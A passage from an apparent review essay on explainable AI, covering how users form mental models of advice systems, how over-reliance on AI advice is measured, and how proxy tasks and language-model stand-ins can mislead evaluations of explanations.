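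Rudin also bases her case on how people use a system's advice. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current charge is, and many judges may not know this. A judge who can read the rules can see what is missing and allow for it. Long questionnaires also lead to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of forms with 130 questions will contain an error.

Craven and Shavlik's networks beat C4.5 on every task, by 13.5 percentage points for heart disease. But TREPAN's tree for heart disease, with about 12 questions, came within 2.7 points of the network. An accurate readable tree existed and C4.5 had failed to find it, so these results are weaker evidence against Rudin on accuracy than they seem. Rudin makes a similar point about older tree learners, which add one condition at a time and never look for the best tree overall, but concedes that searching for the best one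 takes far more computation and expertise.

The case for explanation is stronger with images and text, where the features are pixels or thousands of words. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that worked on any system because many of the best ones were unreadable and future ones might be too. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, but hopes to make them somewhat readable.

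Wachter and colleagues defend explanation by arguing that people affected by a decision need grounds to contest it and advice on what to change, and that a company can supply both without revealing trade secrets. Rudin replies that the smallest change that would alter the decision differs from person to person and doesn't account for circumstances outside the database. Rudin also suggests prohibiting opaque systems for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable system performs equally well, or at least making companies report how accurate a readable system would be.

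*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes no side and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Engineers have good reason to use them this way. LIME exposed a classifier's reliance on newsgroup headers, and Rudin grants that even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed that a medical network was relying on the word "portable" printed on X-rays. An engineer can look through fifty explanations and benefit from the one that reveals a fault, even if several others are misleading. A doctor or loan officer usually sees one explanation of one case and has to decide whether to follow the advice without knowing whether the explanation is misleading.

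## What mental models do users form, and do explanations improve them?

A loan officer who sees an explanation with every application will see hundreds within a few months. The officer builds a mental model of the lending program from these explanations and from how the loans turn out, and relies on that model whenever a recommendation looks odd. An explanation that helps little with one case could therefore still be worth giving if it improved the officer's mental model. Researchers have tested this with office workers, music listeners, students and job applicants. They found that people can learn how a system works quite quickly, but that this knowledge does not always help them notice its mistakes.

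### What a mental model contains

According to the psychologist Donald Norman, people develop mental models naturally as they use a system. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* adds that a person can "run" such a model, trying out an action mentally before choosing it. Someone who has memorized a string of commands for printing a file can print it, but has no model to run when the printer does something unexpected.

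Knowing how a system works does not obviously help people use it. Kieras and Bovair (1983) point out in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* that most people can make an overseas call without knowing how the telephone system works. They propose that such knowledge helps only if people can use it to infer what to do.

To test this, they taught 40 people to operate a panel of switches, buttons and lights so that one of the lights flashed. There were ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half the participants learned them by rote. The other half first learned that the panel controlled the weapons of the starship *Enterprise* from *Star Trek*, and studied a diagram in which power flowed through an energy booster into two accumulators, and from either accumulator to the weapons.

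The story was fiction, but the panel behaved as the diagram indicated. People who knew the diagram learned the procedures faster, remembered them better a week later and carried them out faster, typically by about 20%. They also found far more shortcuts. For example, if the booster's light stayed off, they could infer that no energy would reach either accumulator and report the fault at once, which cut a seven-step procedure to four steps. In a second experiment, people had to work out the procedures themselves. Those with the diagram reasoned from it and needed almost the minimum time, while the others reached similarly correct procedures by trial and error, with much more effort.

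The main accumulator had a light that showed whether it was working, but the secondary one did not. Even a person who fully understood this accurate diagram could therefore discover a fault in the secondary accumulator only by trying to fire.

A user's mental model of an advice program can include how the program works, what it will output and where it fails, and a user may know some of these things without the others. Suppose a lending program adds points for income to points for years in the same job. An officer who knows this can predict that the program will refuse a well-paid nurse who moves between hospitals on short contracts. But the officer may not know that the program is usually wrong about such nurses, and would still get full marks on a simulation test, which only measures how well users predict the program's output.

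In experiments published in 1987, Lehner and Zirk studied people who solved problems with the help of an expert system. Users with an accurate model of the system performed well even when it reasoned about the problem differently than they did. Clancey's NEOMYCIN reasoned like a physician, but these results suggest that a physician can also work well with a program that reasons differently, provided the physician knows how its reasoning differs. That is easier to learn about a set of written rules than about a system that learned its own way of deciding.

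### Wrong beliefs that survived weeks of use

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed eight office workers for six weeks as they used a system that predicted whether their managers could be interrupted. For three months beforehand, software on four managers' computers had asked them once an hour how interruptible they were. The system learned to predict their answers from signals such as typing, open windows and the sound of talking, and was 94% to 98% accurate in tests. A screen outside each manager's office then showed the prediction as a color between red and green. For half the workers, the screen also listed up to three features behind the prediction, such as "talking detected".

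The researchers interviewed the workers before the screens went up and four times afterward. Each worker's general theory of the system changed little. Two thought it followed a simple series of yes-or-no rules, and two thought it recognized what the manager was doing and looked up how important that activity was. Three believed it compared current activity with past averages, which was closest to the truth. Two of those three had never seen the list of features.

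The eighth worker believed throughout that the manager set the color by hand, as if with a remote control. When the screen was red but the manager was free, the worker assumed the manager had finished a task and not yet pressed the key. The list of features on the worker's screen was an explanation intended to correct wrong models, but the worker took the features to be the manager's reasons for choosing the color.

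Beliefs about details changed more. The workers named fewer sources of information as the weeks passed, but the number they named correctly stayed at about two, so a larger share of their beliefs was right. They ruled out sources mainly through their own reasoning. One correctly ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the color had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office, although sound mattered in the predictions for all four managers. Workers who learned of a new source from the screen had nearly always forgotten it a week later.

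Only four people saw each version of the screen, so the study could have missed a small or moderate benefit from the list of features. The list was also incomplete, because Tullio and colleagues displayed only features that people could interpret. For one manager, predictions from those features alone were correct 86.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the full set.

Teaching people directly worked better. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people used a music recommender as they liked for five days. They could rate songs, ask for something more energetic, or tell a station to avoid a type of music. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson in operating the program. Thirty of them had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it judged artists' similarity from descriptions of them, and where it found those descriptions.

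On the first and last days, participants answered six multiple-choice questions about how to get a station to play what they wanted. The researchers scored each answer as correct (+1) or incorrect (−1) and multiplied it by the participant's confidence on a scale of 1 to 4, so the total could range from −24 to +24.

The people who had been taught how the program worked scored higher on both days. The others did not significantly improve over five days of use, but their average confidence that they understood the program rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. That was about the same as the taught group's final average of 5.3.

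Neither the lesson nor a high final score predicted how satisfied people were with the music. People whose scores improved most were more likely to find their effort worthwhile, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the differences between users. A researcher gave the lesson in person, so the study did not show whether a program's own explanations could teach as much.

### Sound explanations and complete ones

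In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behavior with different types of automatic explanation, then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system had done something produced better understanding and stronger trust. Explanations of why it had *not* done something else produced lower understanding, though participants still performed adequately. This may be because a "why not" explanation identifies what blocked one alternative, so the reader has to infer what led to the actual output. The stronger trust does not show that people had become better at recognizing errors.

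In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished an explanation's soundness, the extent to which everything in it is true of the system, from its completeness, the extent to which it covers the whole system. Soundness is close to faithfulness, and a faithful explanation can still leave a great deal out.

Their music recommender used 100 decision trees, which voted on whether a listener would like each song. The soundest explanation described several of the trees. A less sound one described a single tree trained to imitate the vote, much as TREPAN imitates a neural network, and the least sound described a simplified version of that tree with only one question. The researchers made some explanations more complete by adding information, such as a diagram of the whole process and more of the similar listeners whose tastes the program had used. Seventeen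 people each received one of four combinations of soundness and completeness and said why they thought the program had chosen each song.

People given the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding. Those whose explanations were equally sound but left out most of the process scored among the worst. They concentrated on the complicated sheet about each song and had nothing to connect it to. Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best, but they count against the common assumption that ordinary users always need the shortest explanation.

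All 17 participants assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although one of their sheets listed everything it used. One participant read that sheet several times and still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics. People seem to fill gaps in their mental model of a program with whatever they would have considered themselves. This could be dangerous in medicine, because a doctor who assumes that a program has allowed for a patient's other illnesses will not allow for them separately.

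Participants could sometimes tell that an explanation was poor, but not what was wrong with it. Those who saw the one-question tree gave the three lowest ratings for trust, and one of them wondered why the program kept returning to loudness. But they also rated these explanations as incomplete, although the explanations covered the whole process. Across the study, people's ratings for accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

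### Letting users correct the system

A user who corrects a system tests their mental model of it, because they find out whether it responds as they expected. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) treat the rules that a system learns from its user as a program that the user may need to debug. For instance, if an email program files a colleague's message as junk, fixing the problem by adding more examples may take a long time. It would be quicker if the program showed the words that counted against the message and let the user change how much they count.

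Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built and tested a system of this kind. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, they report that it increased participants' understanding by 52%, and that participants corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system.

The approach resembles Davis's TEIRESIAS, which helped a specialist trace a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule. Both depend on a user who knows the right answer. People are the best judges of which music they like or which messages they want to read. But a loan officer cannot be sure who will repay a loan, and could wrongly correct a sound prediction because it conflicted with a prejudice.

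### Feeling that one understands

People often overestimate how well they understand things. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In Rozenblit and Keil's original experiments (2002), people rated how well they understood everyday objects such as zippers, tried to explain how the objects worked, and then lowered their ratings.

In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read SHAP explanations. Participants had to work out how the system behaved in general from several explanations of single predictions. The researchers observed 40 people in moderated sessions and another 107 online. Participants felt they understood the system, but less so once the researchers examined their understanding. A questionnaire that only asks users whether an explanation was clear would miss this drop.

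Training in data science does not reliably prevent this. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists, whose job included finding faults in systems that learn from examples, used SHAP and a readable type of additive model. They observed 11 at work and then surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, examined how people use a list of feature scores. They asked 20 students to think aloud while using five attributes to predict a system's output, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Some saw signed scores, like those of SHAP, which show how strongly each attribute pushed towards one output or the other. Others saw unsigned scores, which show how strongly each attribute supported the system's output but not which output that was.

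Students with signed scores all used roughly the same method, which was to add up the bars, or at least the longest ones. Students with unsigned scores improvised:

- Some picked out the attributes with the highest scores and recalled earlier wines with similar values.
- Some guessed which way each attribute pushed, then added the scores.
- Some looked for patterns in the scores alone. One decided that a wine was of one type whenever vinegar taint had a higher score than alcohol, and ignored how much of either the wine contained.
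- Some became confused and went back to judging by a few attributes, as if there were no explanation.

Rawshan and colleagues then wrote each method as a small mathematical model of memory and comparison. In the simplest version, a person remembers past cases, and each case counts for more if it is recent or resembles the new one:

S(x, x′) = exp(−αd(x, x′) + A)

Here *d* is the distance between the new case *x* and the remembered case *x′*, α is how sharply the person distinguishes between cases, and A falls as the memory ages. The predicted answer has the remembered cases with the largest total S. A person who attends only to the attributes with high scores would calculate *d* from those attributes alone.

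The researchers fitted these models to the answers of 335 people online. When unsigned scores were on the screen, the method that ignores them best matched 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the data set. In general, people who had practiced with either type of score predicted the system better than people who had never seen any, even when the scores were no longer on the screen.

Their success while signed scores were visible means less, because SHAP's contributions add up to the output. Anyone could get the answer by adding the bars, without knowing anything about wine or the system. Once the bars were gone, only 32% to 65% still reasoned by adding. The shares for each method are also estimates from a fitted model. For people with signed scores, a small neural network did better than CoAX on a measure that penalizes complexity (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better), although CoAX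 predicted individual answers more closely.

### Learning where a system goes wrong

All these studies measured knowledge of how a system works or what it will output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) instead studied whether people learn a system's error boundary, the line between cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong. A user who knows this boundary can accept the system's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, even without knowing how the system works.

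Bansal and colleagues varied three things that could make the boundary hard to learn. The first is parsimony, or how briefly someone could describe the boundary. "It is wrong about self-employed people" is more parsimonious than "it is wrong about self-employed people under 30 and about anyone with two mortgages". The second is stochasticity, which is low if the system is always wrong about self-employed people and high if it is wrong about them only some of the time. The third is dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case. People formed better mental models, and made better decisions with the system, when the boundary was simple and consistent and the cases had few features.

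So the most accurate system may not be the best adviser. Suppose an officer has 100 applications and time to investigate 15 of them thoroughly, and a thorough investigation always reveals the right decision. System A is right on 90 applications, and its ten errors follow no pattern. By investigating 15 at random, the officer will catch 1.5 errors on average and end up with 91.5 correct decisions. System B is right on only 85, but it errs only on the 15 applications from self-employed people. An officer who has learned this will investigate those 15 and get all 100 right. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites Bansal's work as evidence that a system that performs well alone can harm joint performance if people cannot predict its behavior.

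Real errors are seldom as orderly as system B's, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of error. Designers can tell users about the pattern instead of waiting for them to find it. In three experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), telling people how a system performed on particular groups of cases could improve the decisions they made with it, though it helped less when failures were already obvious or people could not correct them.

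A user's correct mental model can also go out of date. In another paper from 2019, Bansal's group showed that an update can make a system more accurate but the joint decisions worse. Suppose a new version of system B is right on 90 applications instead of 85. It now gets 12 of the 15 self-employed applicants right, but makes seven new errors among the employees. The officer, who has learned to trust the program about employees, still investigates only the self-employed. The officer therefore catches the three remaining errors among the self-employed but misses the seven new ones, and the number of correct decisions falls from 100 to 93.

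Bansal's group measured the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, it is 78 out of 85, or 92%. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks, and proposed adding a penalty during training for any error that the old version did not make. The penalty usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up to keep what users know about the system valid. Explaining each output would not necessarily help users notice the new errors, since those can look well explained too.

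### Mental models of language models

Before people use a language model, a program that learns from a very large collection of text and generates new text, they usually have some idea of what it is. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* that a short video can change that idea. They randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines that work by certain mechanisms, as tools for certain tasks, or as possible companions. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

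People who saw the companion video attributed more of these capacities to language models than the other groups did. The result held in a second study of 604 people nine months later, which also tested how people used a model's answers to factual questions. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This effect is useful and easy to produce, but a wrong answer that is consistent has no contradiction for the reader to notice.

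Teaching people more about the mechanism had a less welcome result in an experiment with a writing assistant. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, recruited 48 people who knew little about such programs and asked them to write a cover letter. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant worked, including how a language model produced likely continuations and how the program filtered them. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake.

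The researchers expected the people who understood the assistant to supervise it better. A test confirmed that these people knew more about how it worked, and they also found it easier to use. But their letters contained more errors, and they had accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them or edited them, and the researchers rated both groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

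Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much. Most participants in both groups had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so ignorance of them is not the explanation. The result is still uncertain, partly because only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no sign that this explained the result, but with 48 participants they could easily have missed it. In their pilot with eight people, they had found the opposite, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked and 22% of those accepted by the others.

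If the effect is real, it is consistent with the difference between knowing how a system works and knowing where it fails. People who watched the longer video learned where suggestions came from, but not which two of the five were faulty. To find those, they still had to read each suggestion as carefully as if they hadn't seen the video.

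## How can one tell whether an explanation has worked?

Users who are shown an explanation can make more correct decisions than users who are not, simply by accepting more of the program's advice, right and wrong alike. Comparing the number of correct decisions in each group, the obvious test, is therefore not enough to tell whether the explanation has worked. At the end of the 1980s, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen worked out the arithmetic in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* They concluded that users who cannot tell when a program is likely to be wrong should either always accept its advice or always ignore it.

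### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

In their analysis, a user considers a piece of advice and accepts or rejects it. After rejecting it, the user has to solve the problem alone in the time that remains. Four probabilities determine the result:

- *p* is the chance that the advice is right.
- *a* is the chance that the user accepts right advice.
- *b* is the chance that the user accepts wrong advice.
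- *r* is the chance that the user finds the right answer after rejecting the advice.

The accuracy of the person and the program together is then:

ap + r[(1 − a)p + (1 − b)(1 − p)]

The first term is the share of cases in which the user accepts correct advice. The expression in square brackets is the share in which the user rejects the advice, and the user gets a fraction *r* of those right.

Suppose the program is right 70% of the time and the user alone 60% of the time. Considering the advice takes time, so after rejecting it the user is right only 40% of the time. If the user accepts half of all advice, whether right or wrong, joint accuracy is 55%, which is worse than either would do alone. If the user accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, joint accuracy rises to 66% (a later passage of the paper misprints this as 0.68). That is better than the user would do alone, but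 worse than the 70% the user would get by accepting all advice.

Now suppose that an explanation makes the user accept more advice of both kinds, raising *a* and *b* by the same amount *d*. The first term grows by *pd*. The user also rejects *d* fewer cases, which costs *rd* right answers. The overall change is:

(p − r)d

So whenever the program is more accurate than users are after rejecting its advice, accepting more of its advice raises accuracy even if their judgement hasn't improved. In the example, raising both acceptance rates from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and brings joint accuracy to 0.64. These users accept 80% of wrong advice, while the selective user accepts 30% and reaches an accuracy of 0.66. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would think the explanations that produced these results were almost equally good.

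An explanation can pass the test even if it makes users worse at telling right advice from wrong. With these figures, each extra percentage point of right advice accepted adds 0.42 points to accuracy, while each extra point of wrong advice accepted subtracts only 0.12. If acceptance rose from 50% to 60% for right advice and from 50% to 80% for wrong advice, joint accuracy would rise slightly, from 0.55 to 0.556.

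In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting how much people rely on advice separately from how well they choose when to rely on it.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation's most important assumption is that *r* is the same whether the rejected advice was right or wrong, and that it does not change when the explanation changes *a* and *b*.

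The first condition fails for yes-or-no decisions, because a person who rejects the advice is right exactly when the advice is wrong. Joint accuracy becomes ap + (1 − b)(1 − p), and raising both acceptance rates by *d* changes it by (2p − 1)d. Accepting more advice therefore helps whenever the advice is right more than half the time, as it did for the loan officer whose total rose from 62 to 74.

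One remedy is to show participants equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, so that 2p − 1 is zero and accepting more of both kinds leaves the total unchanged. But participants then use a much worse system than they would meet at work, and may come to treat its advice differently.

The user and the program may also fail on the same cases. Lehner and his colleagues consider a program that is right whenever the user would be, so a user who rejects wrong advice never finds the right answer. If the user is right 60% of the time overall, joint accuracy is 0.67. They call the effect small, but they compare 0.67 with the misprinted 0.68, which also assumed a user who is right only 40% of the time after rejecting advice. If *r* is 0.6 and the user's errors are unrelated to the program's, the formula gives 0.74. The loss is therefore about seven points, which strengthens their doubt about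 the popular idea that advice programs should imitate human experts.

Finally, an explanation may change *r*. A rule trace might contain a partial analysis that helps a doctor who has rejected the program's conclusion. If the trace raised *r* from 0.4 to 0.6 for the user who accepts half of all advice, joint accuracy would rise from 0.55 to 0.65 with no change in acceptance. Lehner and colleagues reply that a program could supply the analysis without recommending anything.

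They also show how a person and a program together can outperform either alone. A user who accepts 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice is right 68% of the time, even with a program that is right only 55% of the time. Users can also achieve this by knowing their own limits. If a user can predict 70% of the time whether they will solve a problem, and turns to a program that is right 70% of the time only when they expect to fail, they are right 74% of the time, even though they know nothing about where the program goes wrong.

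### Who changed their mind, and when?

To use the formula, a researcher has to measure how often people accept right and wrong advice. This is hard because a loan officer who agrees with the program might have made the same decision without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice and then let them change their minds.

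Imagine an officer who handles 100 applications in this way:

| Officer's first decision | Program's advice | Applications | Officer's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Right in all 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches to the right answer in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the right answer in 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong in all 10 |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 60 applications on which the officer and the program agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from them whose judgement the officer relied on. They use two measures for the other 40. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who started out wrong and received right advice adopted it, here in 12 of 30 cases, or 40%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who started out right and received wrong advice resisted it, here in 7 of 10 cases, or 70%. On this narrower definition, under-reliance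 means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, which happened 18 times. Over-reliance means giving up a right answer for wrong advice, which happened three times.

Under the broader definition, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice, the same officer over-relied 13 times. In ten of those cases the program only confirmed a mistake the officer had already made. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the broader definition and ten used Schemmer's measures, so over-reliance rates from different experiments often cannot be compared. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also lists experiments that record only how often people switch to the advice or, for numerical estimates, how far they move towards it.

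Reporting only one of Schemmer's measures can make a harmful explanation look helpful. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw only the influential features, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

Even with both measures, the figures need careful interpretation. Schemmer's group asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and about half of the participants saw words highlighted by LIME. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with the highlighting and 29.6% without it. Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with it and 71.9% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers concluded that people had not simply accepted more advice, because that would have reduced self-reliance significantly.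 But the standard errors were about three percentage points in each group, so the true fall in self-reliance could have been as large as ten points, enough to cancel the whole improvement in selectivity.

A better test is whether an explanation changes people's acceptance of right and wrong advice by different amounts. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But their effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

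Asking people for a decision before showing them the advice has drawbacks too. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many people at work see the advice and the case together, and that someone who has committed to an answer may cling to it. This way of measuring reliance can therefore change how much people rely on the advice.

### How much better could the user have done?

An officer who rejects advice that had a 95% chance of being right has made a poor choice, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Measures based on the outcome count the rejection as a success. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares users with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the program are to be right in each case, given everything visible at the time.

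The officer in the table can serve as an example. Suppose the 30 applications on which only the program was right all came from employees, the ten on which only the officer was right all came from self-employed people, and the forms list employment. Four scores then matter:

1. The baseline is the better result of always following the program and always following the officer's first decision, which here is the program's 80.
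2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. Someone who followed the program about employees and the officer about self-employed people would get 90 right.
3. The officer's actual score is 69. In the 40 disagreements, the officer sided with the program 15 times, whereas the ideal decision-maker would have done so 30 times.
4. The last score belongs to someone who also sided with the program exactly 15 times but chose the best 15 cases. That person would get 75 right.

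The officer falls 21 decisions short of the benchmark. Of these, 15 (90 − 75) come from siding with the program too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other six (75 − 69) come from siding with it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. This officer would therefore gain most from siding with the program more often. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here ten decisions, so that they can compare experiments with different scoring.

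The method changed how Guo's group interpreted a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with a program's help. Explanations had not noticeably improved their scores, and Bansal's team suspected that people relied on the program too much when it gave explanations. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the program's advice too often, but found that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Advising such users to be more skeptical in general would therefore do little good. They need help recognizing which of the program's answers are likely to be wrong, and a description of its decision rule, such as LIME or SHAP provides, may not give them that.

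The same analysis can show that an experiment had little chance of finding any benefit. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the program was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would have gained hardly anything from the participants' opinions, so no explanation could have made the person and the program together much better than the program alone.

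An ideal decision-maker would never need an explanation, because the program computes it from the case and its own advice, which the decision-maker already has and understands perfectly. An explanation can therefore be valuable only by helping real people, who have limited time and attention, use the information they already have.

The benchmark is difficult to estimate. When every case is a different text, the simplest calculation treats the outcomes as if an ideal reader could have known them all, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo's team repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped and reached the same conclusions. The framework also assumes that the user chooses between their own first answer and the program's, so it does not cover a doctor who combines the two into a third.

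### What people like and what helps them

Experiments with real decisions are expensive, so researchers often use easier substitutes. They ask people whether they trust the system and like its explanations, or they give them a proxy task, an artificial exercise such as predicting the system's output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether these substitutes lead to the same conclusions as experiments with real decisions.

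Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals. A simulated program judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the program would decide. In the actual task, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the program's advice and explanations. The explanations showed similar meals for half of the photographs and listed ingredients for the other half.

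| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions in the proxy task | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred in the actual task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made real decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they caught far more of the program's errors when shown similar meals. In one case, the program mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a person could discover by comparing the pictures. The proxy task would not have revealed the difference in errors caught, because predictions were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation. Counting correct decisions would not have revealed it either, because only a quarter of the advice was wrong and total accuracy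 was nearly the same.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can skip it. A small follow-up study supports this. When 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, much like people in the proxy task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. The main results also held when the researchers repeated both experiments. But the program was simulated and the stakes were low, so the size of the gap may not carry over to loans or medicine.

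Questionnaires are only a moderate guide even to how much advice people follow. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the advice, and so accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people did so.

### Making simulation tests fair

Predicting a system's output can still be a useful test of what people have understood, if the explanation doesn't reveal that output. SHAP's scores reveal it to anyone who adds them up. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests to avoid this problem. In forward simulation, people study some explained cases and then predict the output for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the case.

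The participants were 32 students with some training in statistics or computer science, and the systems classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes from census records. Everyone took the test first without explanations and then with them, so that the researchers could measure the improvement. The system was wrong on half of the cases in the forward test, because otherwise people could do well just by giving the true answer.

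Most of the five explanation methods made no clear difference. LIME improved predictions by 11 percentage points on the income data but by only one point on the reviews. Explanations that showed a similar past case improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. These two results are less certain than they look because the researchers made 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it would help them.

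One explanation failed because it identified a word that was enough for a positive rating but didn't show how the system would rate the text without it. The system had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained this with the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the rating of a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words.

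Researchers now apply the same tests to language models' explanations of their own answers, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). But as with the asthma rule, a person can predict a system's output perfectly without noticing that its advice is wrong.

### Can language models stand in for human subjects?

Language models are much cheaper to test than people, and several groups have tried using them as substitute participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave adapted versions of five human experiments to 14 models. They expected the models to rank the explanations in the same order as people did, but not to reproduce people's exact scores. The average agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

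This is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five experiments compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three conditions would score 0.5 or higher half the time. The experiment on reliance compared advice with explanations to no advice at all, so a model could match the human ranking whether or not explanations help anyone reject wrong advice. A second version, in which the task was to classify short biographies, left little room for improvement because the models did so well without help.

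Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem when language models took simulation tests. The researchers balanced the cases so that always giving the true answer would score 0.5. On several data sets, models scored above 0.7 without seeing any explanations or examples of the system's behavior, apparently because they tended to make some of the same mistakes as the system. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. In a task about telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, two methods produced different explanations of the dentist class that both scored 0.712. One listed words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and the other listed academic words such as "Professor", which counted against the class.

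Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" did not solve the problem. Poché and colleagues created a decoy explanation that revealed only which name belonged to which label, and it beat every real method. They recommend including such a decoy in every test of this kind, along with more cases where the system is wrong.

Models may be especially poor substitutes for people in studies of over-reliance. If Buçinca and her colleagues are right, people miss errors partly because they avoid the effort of reading explanations closely, and a model given the explanation in its instructions may not reproduce that behavior. Kenny and colleagues suggest using models to compare candidate explanations cheaply, then testing the most promising ones on people.

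## Did early explanation facilities improve judgement or only agreement?

Builders of expert systems expected explanations to make users more willing to accept good advice and better able to reject bad advice. For decades, most experiments tested only the first. Researchers gave auditors, business students and insolvency specialists advice with explanations, and measured how much they came to agree with it. A few researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice, and many people followed it.

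### What physicians asked for

MYCIN's developers assumed from early on that doctors would want explanations. To test this, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) sent questionnaires to physicians around Stanford for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of the 146 who replied, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 were among the 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors whom the researchers had approached. The physicians rated 15 possible abilities of a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

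| What the program should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions on diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thinking | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
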